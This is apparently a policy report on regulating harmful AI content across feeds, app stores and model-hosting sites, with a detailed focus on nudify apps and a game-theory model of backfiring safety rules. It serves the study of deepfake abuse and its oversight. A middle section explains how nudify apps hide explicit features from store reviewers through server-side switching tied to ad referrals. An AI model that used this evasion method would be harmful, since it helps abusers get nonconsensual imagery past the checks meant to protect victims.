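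Instagram was already restricting some AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the decisions it reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026. About 9% concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and in nearly all of those cases Instagram removed the post or reduced its reach. The database doesn't show how much harmful AI content Instagram missed.

### What new accounts see

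Recommenders can also spread AI content to people who never asked for it. The video-editing company Kapwing found that low-effort AI videos made up more than half of the posts TikTok recommended to new accounts, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective*. "Low-effort" is a matter of judgement, and the finding covers only new accounts, when TikTok has little data about the user. Long-standing users may see much less.

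In Rijsbosch and colleagues' searches on risky topics, the share of posts with an AI label ranged from 1% on X to 19% on Instagram. These figures count only labelled posts, so a platform that misses more AI content appears to have less of it.

Labels alone may not do much to reduce this spread. Tubefilter cites a 2025 study in which labels didn't significantly change how users engaged with posts. Other research that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that engagement can fall when content has an AI label. Regulators might welcome that drop, but it also gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI.

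The best way to find out whether changing a feed reduces harm is a field experiment, in which a platform changes the feed for some users and compares them with others. TikTok has had the means to do this. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old boy who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. His death shows why it is ethically difficult to withhold a possible safety measure from children, although a single case can't establish whether the changes worked.

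### The EU's finding on TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. The feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. According to the Commission, this can trap people in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image and damage their mental health.

Martin reports that investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's own rules. One video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but hundreds in a row could hurt a teenager with an eating disorder. TikTok controls that sequence, and a developer that helped make one of the videos couldn't see it. Putting an AI label on each video wouldn't interrupt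 the sequence.

The Commission also found that TikTok's existing remedies don't work well. It considers TikTok's attempts to mix in other subjects ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), and it can still challenge the evidence. The case isn't specifically about AI content. It is stronger evidence that a feed can cause harm that no single post would cause than that platforms know how to prevent that harm.

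### When one viewer is enough

Limiting reach does much less to reduce a harm that needs only a small audience, such as a fake nude of a schoolgirl. If a boy sends the image to a classmate in a private message and the classmate forwards it, the platform's recommender plays no part in either step.

Encryption makes AI content harder to stop. On a service such as WhatsApp, only the people in a conversation can read its messages, so the company can't scan them on its servers. If a boy sends a classmate an AI-generated picture, the company can close his account if somebody reports him, but by then the classmate has seen it. Limiting reach also doesn't stop a scammer who sends a cloned voice message to just one grandmother.

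Platforms' ability to reduce reach is a good reason to give them duties over mass deception and harmful feeds. But reducing reach can't replace safeguards in the tools that make fake nudes, because the best chance to stop a boy from sending one in a private message is before he has it.

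## Can app stores keep harmful AI apps out?

If the boy gets the picture from an app, an app store can act before he installs it. Apple and Google both already ban nudify apps, so these apps show how well the stores enforce the ban.

### How review works

An app maker submits its program with a name, a description, screenshots and answers to a questionnaire about its content. Software scans the app for malware and other problems, and a human reviewer may open it and try the main features. Updates are reviewed too. Once an app is on sale, the store relies on its own checks and on complaints from users and journalists. It can warn the maker, remove the app or terminate the maker's account.

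The process depends heavily on the maker's honesty. The questionnaire answers determine the age rating, so a false answer can produce a false rating. DreamFace, a video app that would show a clothed woman taking her top off, had a rating of 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up on Apple's App Store. (Google says that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play.)

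Many AI apps also run mostly on the maker's servers. The maker can change what those servers produce without submitting an update, so an app that blocked a reviewer's request to undress the person in a test photo in March might allow it in April.

### Three investigations

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against abuses by large technology companies, tested the stores three times in 2026, using AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist.

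| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search method** | Terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list of apps from CNBC | Top 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms, on a 13-year-old's accounts |
| **Nudify apps found** | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 20 on Google Play, 18 on the App Store | 135 in total |
| **The apps' total downloads** | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
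| **The apps' total revenue** | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| **Removed or suspended afterwards** | 31 by Google, 28 by Apple | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple | Some by both companies |

The Tech Transparency Project's January report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, found 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores. It defined nudify apps broadly, including those that could show a clothed woman in a bikini. The testers used only free features, and they counted some apps because the home screen advertised undressing templates for paying customers. Fewer than 64 apps would therefore probably produce a full nude.

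In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* found that about 40% of the apps in the search results could digitally undress women. The stores also promoted these apps. Autocomplete suggested search terms that led to more of them, and in three of the seven Apple searches the first result was an advertisement for one. Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. Google showed a row of sponsored apps that included Magic AI, which displayed the same woman clothed and naked and invited users to upload a photo of a real person.

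For its October report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project created four accounts for a fictitious 13-year-old boy, two with each company. One account in each pair had parental controls. By then, both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", an improvement on April. But searches for terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI kiss" still worked, and all four accounts could download dozens of nudify apps.

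Parental controls failed largely because they filter apps by age rating, and many of the ratings were wrong. Laws that make app stores check users' ages would have the same weakness, since a store that knows a user is 13 would still offer him an unsuitable app if the app was wrongly rated for his age.

The October test used twice as many search terms as the April test and covered more results for each, so the rise from 64 apps to 135 doesn't show that the problem doubled.

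The $3.9 billion is the total revenue of the 135 apps, some of which people use mainly for other things, such as retouching holiday photos. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), by a campaign director at the advocacy group UltraViolet, wrongly describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30%, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that came from fake nudes.

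### What a listing doesn't reveal

Store reviewers could find some nudify apps by reading the listings, but many listings don't show that an app can be used this way. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They tested the 155 working apps that let a user put any face on any body. In each app, they tried to put the faces from four AI-generated pictures of clothed people onto nude bodies. The pictures showed a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin.

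Of the 155 apps tested, 109 (70%) made all four fake nudes, 30 refused all four, and 16 refused some. None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned making nudes. There was also no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity, advertised uses or terms of service. An app could prohibit pornography in its terms and then produce it without warning.

Testing the app is therefore much more informative than reading about it, although one test picture may not be enough. Eight of the 16 inconsistent apps failed only on people with dark skin. Reface, the most popular app in the study, refused three of the pictures but made a fake nude of the man with dark skin. Reface's lawyer told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant with its policies. Google may have checked the app at a different time from the study,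 or it may have missed the problem by testing too few pictures.

Apple and Google can easily afford this kind of testing. If testing an app takes half an hour, a tester costs $40 an hour, and a subscription costs $6, close to the average price the researchers found for unsafe apps, each test would cost $26. Testing all 420 apps monthly would then cost about $131,000 a year. The stores would have to test many other AI image apps too, but even 20 times that amount would be small for either company.

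A legal problem may discourage them. Testers need nude images, and Daffalla and colleagues want lawmakers to protect good-faith testing with AI-generated ones.

### Apps that hide from reviewers

Some app makers show reviewers a harmless version of their app. iDrop News' *Apple Is Losing the Battle against Deepfake AI Image Apps* describes apps that hide their real features from anyone near Apple's offices in California, where its reviewers work. Developers can do this with ready-made code.

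On 2 November 2026, Wired reported on a much larger operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), the investigation found more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many posing as language tutors, workout coaches and similar tools. That total includes domains, so the number of apps was smaller, although Sherman describes the network as over 400 apps. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited.

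One of the apps, Viefur, offered to turn photos of pets into human-like portraits. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, explained how such an app could hide an explicit version behind a harmless one. After being downloaded, the app sent a server information about the user's language and where they had come from. The server's reply determined which version the user saw.

An advertisement on Facebook or Instagram was apparently one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who opened Viefur directly might see only pet portraits, but a user who tapped one of the network's advertisements before installing the app could get dozens of pornographic templates and a button for uploading someone's photo.

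An ordinary review would miss this trick, and testing Viefur with more photographs wouldn't help if the server always sent the tester the pet version. A reviewer would have to use an ordinary phone and account and arrive through the advertisement, as a customer would. Bouchaud worked out the trick from outside, so Apple and Google presumably could have too, but it takes far more work than the basic face-swap test, and they would have to know which advertisements to follow.

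Meta had that information. It says it banned the operator in 2025, a year before the Wired report. It is unclear whether Meta told Apple or Google, but a duty to share such findings would give a store a reason to check the same operator's apps.

Apple removed 19 apps after Wired's investigation, but removal mainly protects people who haven't installed the app yet. In the October test, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on the test phones, because the installed copies could still connect to the makers' servers. A stronger duty could require stores to disable installed copies of the worst apps, as Google's Play Protect software already does with some malware.

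### Apple changes its rules

*Apple updates App Store rules* (Moon, 2026) reported on 17 October that Apple had tightened its guidelines. The announcement came three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple to comment on its October findings. The new guidelines explicitly prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tighten the rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", which covers apps like Viefur.

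Sherman dismisses the change because Apple's policies already prohibited nudify apps. That is fair for apps made to create nudified images, but the older guidelines were weaker on ordinary face-swap apps. Daffalla and colleagues point out that those guidelines addressed objectionable content in an app, not harmless-looking apps that users could easily misuse. The new wording could close that gap if Apple applies it to any app that makes such images, whatever its main purpose.

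Google's record suggests that better-worded rules won't be enough to keep harmful apps out. When Daffalla and colleagues did their tests, Google Play already required AI apps to block prohibited content, while Apple had no equivalent rule. Even so, 59% of the face-swap apps on Google's store made all four fake nudes in the tests, compared with 80% on Apple's.

### San Francisco's letters

In July 2026, San Francisco's elected City Attorney, David Chiu, tried to make the app stores act. He had already sued makers, in a case against 16 nudify websites (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). By June 2025, ten sites had closed and one company, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

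On 16 July, Chiu sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google remove five. He accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography by listing the apps, processing payments and taking a commission. TechSpot reports that he also wanted them to review their stores regularly. He gave them 28 days to respond and warned of penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

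The letters rely on AB 621, a California law passed in 2025. A California Legislature analysis names Chiu as the source of the bill. According to CalMatters, the law lets a person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" its illegal creation or disclosure. *CA AB621* caps damages at $50,000, or $250,000 for a malicious violation, and also lets certain public attorneys sue.

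It is normally hard to prove what a company knew, but AB 621 makes this easier with a 30-day rule. Suppose a woman finds an app that made a fake nude of her and sends the app's payment company enough evidence that the app is an illegal deepfake pornography service. If the company doesn't take all necessary steps within 30 days to stop providing the services that keep the app running, the law presumes it acted knowingly or recklessly. A public prosecutor can also send the evidence.

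This duty requires a store to respond to evidence. It doesn't require the store to test apps before anyone complains, so victims, prosecutors and researchers still have to find the harmful ones. A store could also argue that a face-swap app with many innocent users isn't a deepfake pornography service.

Google removed all five apps and said it had suspended hundreds of others. Apple told 9to5Mac (*Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*) that it had removed three apps, was terminating their makers' accounts, and had told the makers of four others to fix violations or face removal, which leaves one of the eight apps unaccounted for.

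Two letters quickly led to eight removals, while the lawsuit against the makers had closed ten sites by June 2025. But the lawsuit also led to a court order banning Briver's owners from running such sites, whereas a maker removed from a store may be able to return under another name.

The size of any penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted each of Apple's eight apps as one violation, the minimum would be $200,000, a negligible amount for Apple. If it counted each payment or picture separately, the total could be enormous.

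### Could Section 230 block a lawsuit?

Chiu doesn't appear to have sued Apple or Google over the apps by early December. If he does, they will probably argue that Section 230 protects them from civil claims under state law.

That defence looks stronger against a claim about listings than a claim about payments, as in the casino-app litigation. AB 621 suits a payments claim fairly well because it targets services that keep an illegal business running.

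Even a successful claim about payments would not affect some apps. Collart, an app in the January report, let Google Play users make up to four videos a day without paying if they watched advertisements. Daffalla and colleagues conclude that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule probably doesn't apply to app stores, because the stores host the apps and not the images.

### Why Grok stayed in the stores

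In January 2026, three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. Both companies kept the apps, while removing dozens of smaller nudify apps.

Apple threatened to remove Grok but never did, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026). The threat may have helped persuade xAI to restrict the image tool, but regulators in several places were investigating at the same time, so it is impossible to know how much difference Apple made.

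There was a reasonable argument for keeping X, because removing it would have punished a huge number of users who had nothing to do with the pictures, when xAI could fix the problem by changing one feature. The argument is weaker for the separate Grok app, which Apple could have removed without taking away anyone's social network. Removing either app would also have meant a public fight with a powerful company, unlike removing a small face-swap app.

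State authorities mostly took action against the developer. On 16 January, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced California's demand that xAI stop the creation and distribution of the images. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

By April, Grok's own app refused the Tech Transparency Project's requests to undress women. But Uncensored AI, another company's app that used Grok to make images, turned a picture of a clothed woman into a topless one. The app's maker, Masaki Matsushita, said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened its moderation.

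Apple could have found this problem by testing Uncensored AI, but not by testing Grok's own app. xAI was in a better position to fix it in every app that used its model.

### Are the stores unable or unwilling?

One explanation for all these failures is that the stores can't see everything an app does. App makers hide features, change their servers after review and write innocent descriptions. Outside investigations also count only the apps that got through, not the ones the stores blocked. Apple says it has proactively rejected many nudify apps, and if it rejects 95 of every 100, investigators can find only the other five.

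The other explanation is that the stores can see enough to catch harmful apps but have little reason to look. The Tech Transparency Project found dozens of them using obvious search terms and free features. Apple and Google had better access than its testers and still sold advertisements for some of them. Concealment is an unlikely explanation for Magic AI, whose advertised templates included one called "AI remove clothes".

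Quick removals after a report only partly support the second explanation. They show that the stores can judge an app once somebody names it, but not that the stores knew about it beforehand. In an earlier case, 404 Media found that Apple removed three apps only after reporters sent it links. 404 Media took this as a sign that Apple couldn't find the apps itself, though Apple may not have looked for them.

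The commissions give the stores a financial interest in nudify apps, though probably not a decisive one. The two stores together would have earned at most $35 million over several years from the January apps' $117 million of lifetime revenue. Apple's annual revenue is more than $400 billion, so it is unlikely to be protecting these apps for the money. Neglect is a more plausible explanation, since looking for the apps takes staff time and missing them has usually brought only a few days of bad publicity.

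The evidence suggests that openly sexual apps and basic face-swap tools get into app stores through neglect, while networks like Viefur's get in through disguise. A legal duty can do much more about neglect than about disguise. The duty should go beyond the paperwork checks in China's Article 13 and require stores to test AI image apps with several pictures, both before listing them and at intervals afterwards.

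A regulator could check compliance by repeating the April test every few months. If 40% of the apps in the results can still make a fake nude image of a stranger, the store isn't doing enough, however many apps it says it has removed. A low figure would be less conclusive, because apps might be showing the regulator's testers only harmless features, such as pet portraits.

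## Can sites that host downloadable models prevent misuse?

People can run an open-weight model on their own computer without using an app store, but they first have to download it, usually from a model host such as Hugging Face or Civitai. The download is the last point at which a company can refuse to provide the model.

A model's description and sample images often make its purpose plain. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight hosts, counting copies and versions separately. All openly advertised something that at least one major host restricts. More than three quarters of the listings gave the trigger words that make the model produce the subject it specializes in. The researchers searched for words such as "nudify", so they would have missed models whose makers hid the purpose.

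The download count is much less informative. From 10,000 downloads, a host can't tell whether people made ten fake nudes or a million.

A host could run a model before listing it, as an app store can test an app, but the results may not clearly show which models to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models, using an AI judge to score how harmful their pictures were from 1 to 5. On requests for their own speciality, the models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with the trigger words. The general-purpose models they were built on averaged 3.07 across all the requests. A host that refused every model capable of producing harmful pictures would also have to refuse these general-purpose models, which huge numbers of people use for ordinary art.

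### Part content, part tool

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) argues that hosting sites struggle to prevent misuse because a model both contains content and works as an open-ended tool.

A downloadable model can memorize its training data and so contain some of that content. Research found that the language model GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt makes a model reproduce a copyrighted article, hosting the model is much like hosting the article. A model can also combine scattered facts into a new biography of someone, in which case there is no single item in the training data for a host to find.

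A host could judge a model by the uploader's intent, its actual misuse, or its potential for misuse. The model's description often reveals the uploader's intent. Hosts usually learn of actual misuse only when someone reports it, and a rule against any model that could be misused would cover almost every capable image generator.

Hugging Face had to improvise in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. He had trained this language model on a notoriously hateful 4chan message board and let it post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without the one-click tools. Staff later blocked all access because they couldn't find a way to limit it to researchers. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and this one could have helped people who study toxic speech.

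A year later, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Staff cited the underlying software's licence, which banned political use. The licence was a poor reason to delete satire, and the removal shows how much discretion hosts have.

GitHub, a site for sharing software, removed copies of the undressing app DeepNude in 2019 but kept a popular face-swapping project whose rules called for responsible use. Several copies of DeepNude were still on the site in late 2023.

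Civitai, which specializes in image models, banned sexual pictures of real people in 2023 but still allowed models that imitate real people, so users could download a model and make the pictures on their own computers. It also ran a "bounty" system, which *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes as paid requests that other users compete to fulfil. A bounty gives the host unusually good evidence of intent, since the customer writes down what they want before anyone makes it.

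### Nearly 15 million downloads

In their count of models that imitate real people, Hawkins and colleagues also found that users had exploited the gap in Civitai's rules, downloading the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" 14,908,183 times by December 2024.

One study reviewed the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Fewer than 200 of these variants were on Hugging Face.

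It is harder to say how many of the celebrity models were for making fake nudes. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai's ban on sexual pictures of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid the "nude" tag, so the true share could be much higher than 0.2%. Some of the people imitated weren't celebrities in the usual sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

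Two findings suggest that a determined host could prevent a lot of misuse. A small group had uploaded many of the models, and one user alone had uploaded 975. Civitai also did enforce its ban on realistic depictions of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for AI-made child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed for realistic pictures of minors.

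### Australia regulates hosts by name

Few hosts are large enough to fall under the DSA's heaviest duties. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, below the threshold of 45 million.

Australia has a category for them regardless of size. Its Designated Internet Services standard, in force since 22 December 2024, regulates "model distribution platforms". A service is one if its purposes include making machine learning models available and it lets users upload them. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, set out the main duties in emails to GitHub:

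- The host's terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimize the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.
- The host must enforce its terms, give users a way to report problems, and investigate complaints.
- If it learns that someone has used a model to make such material, it must take appropriate action on the model.
- It must have systems to disrupt and deter people from storing or sharing the material itself on the site.

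These duties could help a schoolgirl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her. They do much less for an adult woman targeted in the same way, because the duty on uploaders covers only child exploitation and terrorism.

A later code, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), covers material such as pornography and self-harm content. It uses the same definition and gives hosts a fixed list of duties instead of requiring a risk assessment. Under its notes, an uploaded model counts as part of the host's service, but a picture that someone makes with it and keeps elsewhere doesn't. This distinction seems sensible because the host can inspect the model but will never see the picture.

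eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) explains the penalties. A court can fine an individual up to 30,000 penalty units of A$330 each, and a company five times as much, which comes to A$49.5 million per contravention. eSafety can seek a penalty directly for a breach of the standard. For a breach of the code, it must first direct the company to comply.

GitHub disputed that it was a model distribution platform, noting that it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 mebibytes and that most models are far bigger. eSafety replied that users could split a model into several files or use GitHub's separate system for large files, and that being "ill-suited" to hosting models was irrelevant. GitHub then objected that it couldn't detect misuse of models it doesn't run.

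No host can monitor what people do with a model on their own computers, but this rules out only some of the duties. GitHub, for example, can still set terms of use, read complaints, and remove a model after police or researchers show how people have used it.

### What Hugging Face changed

In November 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it showing real children. All account holders must now take steps to minimize the risk that their models will generate such material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns that an uploader hasn't complied, it must enforce the terms or face penalties. A regulator in one fairly small market therefore appears to have changed a contract that applies worldwide.

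Enforcement is harder to judge. Six months later, Wang and colleagues' data still included 621 openly advertised harmful models on Hugging Face. They also traced links from an archive site to 3,820 model files in 942 Hugging Face repositories (user-created folders). About 80% of these repositories had a blank description or none.

This doesn't prove that anyone broke the new terms. Most of the models in the study were for sexual content or copyrighted characters, which the new terms don't specifically address. But an uploader who writes no description gives Hugging Face no sign that he has taken steps to reduce the risk, and other users have little to report. Hugging Face could require a description before it makes a model public. It could also start with the uploaders of those 3,820 files, who numbered only 424.

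### California's rule on hidden marks

California's AB 853, passed in 2025, gives hosts a narrower duty. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to put the disclosures required by state law into its output. The rule is meant to make AI content recognizable, so a model for making fake nudes could comply by including the disclosures in its images.

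The marks will also be easy to lose. Gorwa and Veale point out that safety features in downloadable models usually sit in separate code, which users can delete. Few makers of harmful models include such features. Of the 1,141 complete models in Wang and colleagues' collection, 45 came with a standard filter for harmful pictures, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off.

The other 22,806 models were LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger model produces and do nothing on their own. It is unclear whether a LoRA counts as a generative AI system under AB 853. If it doesn't, the duty doesn't cover the most common way of imitating a particular person.

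### Where Civitai's models went

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Civitai sells credits to its users, so a payment company that withdrew its service could do more immediate damage than most regulators. The same pressure wouldn't work on people who share files for free.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that members of the deepfake community archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and soon uploaded them to Hugging Face.

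An earlier wave of copying coincided with Civitai tightening its rules on 23 April 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the largest monthly rise in harmful models came that April, mostly on an archive site with no published content policy. Nearly 79% of that month's additions to the archive were dated 24 April and came from Civitai. The timing suggests a reaction to the new rules, but a bulk import that the archive had already planned would look the same. By May 2026, the archive listed 8,318 harmful models, of which 997 had disappeared from Civitai.

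The archive matters to people who make fake nudes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 98.7% of the explicit models shared on one 4chan board came through a single archive of removed models. (The paper withholds the site's name to avoid sending it more visitors.)

Some of the trade may also have moved to forums and file-sharing networks. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about making fake nudes. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. In one exchange, a user recommended a maker who shared his models only by torrent, which lets users copy files directly from one another. But the data began in June, after the ban, so the rise can't be compared with levels before it.

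None of these studies measured total downloads before and after the ban, which would settle the question. The number of copies is a poor substitute. The 5,000 models moved to Hugging Face equal about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai. Most may therefore have become harder to find, but other people could have saved more of them, and volunteers probably saved the popular ones first.

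When a site removes a model, any copy that survives elsewhere is less convenient than a searchable page with sample pictures. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 3.7% of requests for pictures or tools in the 4chan threads they studied got a reply that supplied one. Some users learn to make fakes themselves. Of 71 named users who went on to post fakes during the study, 40 had first been in contact with people who taught the methods. As with app stores, removal probably deters casual users more than people willing to work through a tutorial.

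Moderation by hosting sites also protects celebrities more than people who aren't famous. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 98.6% of the explicit models made to imitate a specific person targeted female celebrities, but 55.8% of the fakes on the board in the study showed people who weren't famous. Newer tools can undress or animate a victim from a single photograph, so users no longer need to train a model on 20 pictures of her. A host can refuse a model advertised for undressing people, but it has a much weaker case for refusing a general video model such as Wan, which produced two thirds of the fake videos in the study. Wan's developers report that they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but users then trained it further to make explicit videos.

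Hosts could cooperate to make it harder for banned files to reappear on other sites. Wang and colleagues recommend sharing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file, so that when one site bans a file, the others can recognize exact copies. This would catch a lot of copying, since two of the Hugging Face repositories held an identical set of 9,982 files. It would not catch files that had been slightly altered, because their codes would be different, and it would not affect an archive that ignores bans.

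### The burden on open research

A similar dispute arose over software in 2021, when GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server. Criminals were already using the flaws, but publishing such code after a fix is normal practice because it helps defenders test their systems. Security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. After a public consultation, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.

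A broad duty on model hosts could cause the same problem. In its emails to GitHub, eSafety cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image model that people have used to make child abuse material and whose training data included some. The case for removing that model is unusually strong. But if hosts had to remove every general model that somebody misused, researchers would lose access to the models they study, even though offenders would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

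Small hosts would also struggle with the cost. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, when it hosted tens of thousands of models. Strict rules might drive users to peer-to-peer sites, and at least one such site, designed to prevent moderation, launched that year.

These are good reasons not to make hosts predict every possible misuse, but weak ones for letting a host keep a model whose own description advertises it for undressing women in images, or ignore a complaint about one. Deleting such a listing takes minutes and does little harm to researchers.

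For models with both dangerous and legitimate uses, a host can limit downloads to approved people. Hugging Face lets uploaders ask for contact details first, but Gorwa and Veale note that hosts don't check whether the details are real. Stricter vetting can fail as well. Meta initially restricted its LLaMA language model to researchers, but people quickly put it on BitTorrent to get around the restriction.

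## Does a duty on one layer weaken safety at another?

A duty on one company can also affect how careful another company is. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer explains how a safety rule for AI apps could make them less safe by comparing it to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient they serve but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers may check less carefully because they know the restaurants will do it.

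His argument comes from a mathematical model in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). If it is right, a duty's effect can't be judged one layer at a time, as it is in the earlier net-benefit formula.

### How the model works

A developer trains an AI model and brings it to a safety level β₀. An app maker then adapts it for one market, such as summarizing doctors' notes, and can raise safety to a final level β₁. The two companies share the revenue, which is r for each unit of final safety. The developer gets a share δ and the app maker gets the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the app maker. Their payoffs are:

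Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

App maker: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The app maker moves last, so we solve for its choice first. Additional safety earns it (1 − δ)r per unit and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀) per unit. It adds safety until the two are equal, so β₁ = β₀ + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁).

The app maker therefore adds the same amount of safety however much the developer provides, so each unit the developer adds raises final safety by one unit. That unit earns the developer δr and costs it 2c₀β₀, so the developer chooses β₀ = δr/(2c₀), where the two are equal.

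### A rule that lowers safety

Take r = 2, δ = 0.5 and c₀ = c₁ = 1, and hold the revenue split fixed. The table shows what happens under five sets of rules:

| Minimum safety levels | Developer's level (β₀) | Final level (β₁) | Developer's payoff | App maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| App maker 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| App maker 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
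| Developer 0.5, app maker 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Developer 0.6, app maker 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Setting a minimum of 0.9 for the app maker lowers the product's final safety from 1.0 to 0.9. With the minimum in place, the developer can do nothing and leave the app maker to reach 0.9 alone. The developer loses 0.1 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs. The app maker spends 0.81 to earn 0.9, which is a bad deal but better than quitting and earning nothing.

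With these numbers, any app-maker minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. Below 0.75, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved.

A minimum of 1.2 raises final safety to 1.2, but the developer still contributes very little, only enough to keep the app maker from losing money and quitting.

Adding a developer minimum of 0.5 to the 0.9 rule brings final safety back to 1.0. A minimum of 0.3 wouldn't be enough. The developer would do exactly 0.3 and earn 0.81, still more than 0.75. Final safety would stay at 0.9.

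### What the paper proves

In the paper's model, the two companies can also bargain over the revenue split once they know the rules, but bargaining doesn't remove the problem. In the paper's example, with r = 1, final safety is 0.50 without rules and 0.49 with a minimum of 0.49 for the app maker. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a larger game with different rules and splits, and found cases of backfiring under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

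The paper proves that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, there is a weak rule for app makers that lowers safety. A weak rule is one that requires no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway. In a June 2025 version, the companies can invest in performance as well as safety, and the result still holds if they would have invested in both without any rule. If they would have invested only in performance, safety starts at zero and can't fall.

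The paper's other, more encouraging main finding is that suitable rules for both companies can leave both better off. In the last row of the table, each earns 0.84 instead of 0.75. They couldn't rely on a private promise to achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.6, the app maker would earn 0.85 by stopping at 1.1 and only 0.84 by going on to 1.2. The developer would expect this and so wouldn't reach 0.6. A legal minimum makes both promises believable. The proof assumes that work on safety doesn't make work on performance much cheaper or much more expensive.

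All of this is theory. Laufer writes that the model doesn't measure any existing law, and the mathematics covers one developer and one app maker with no competitors.

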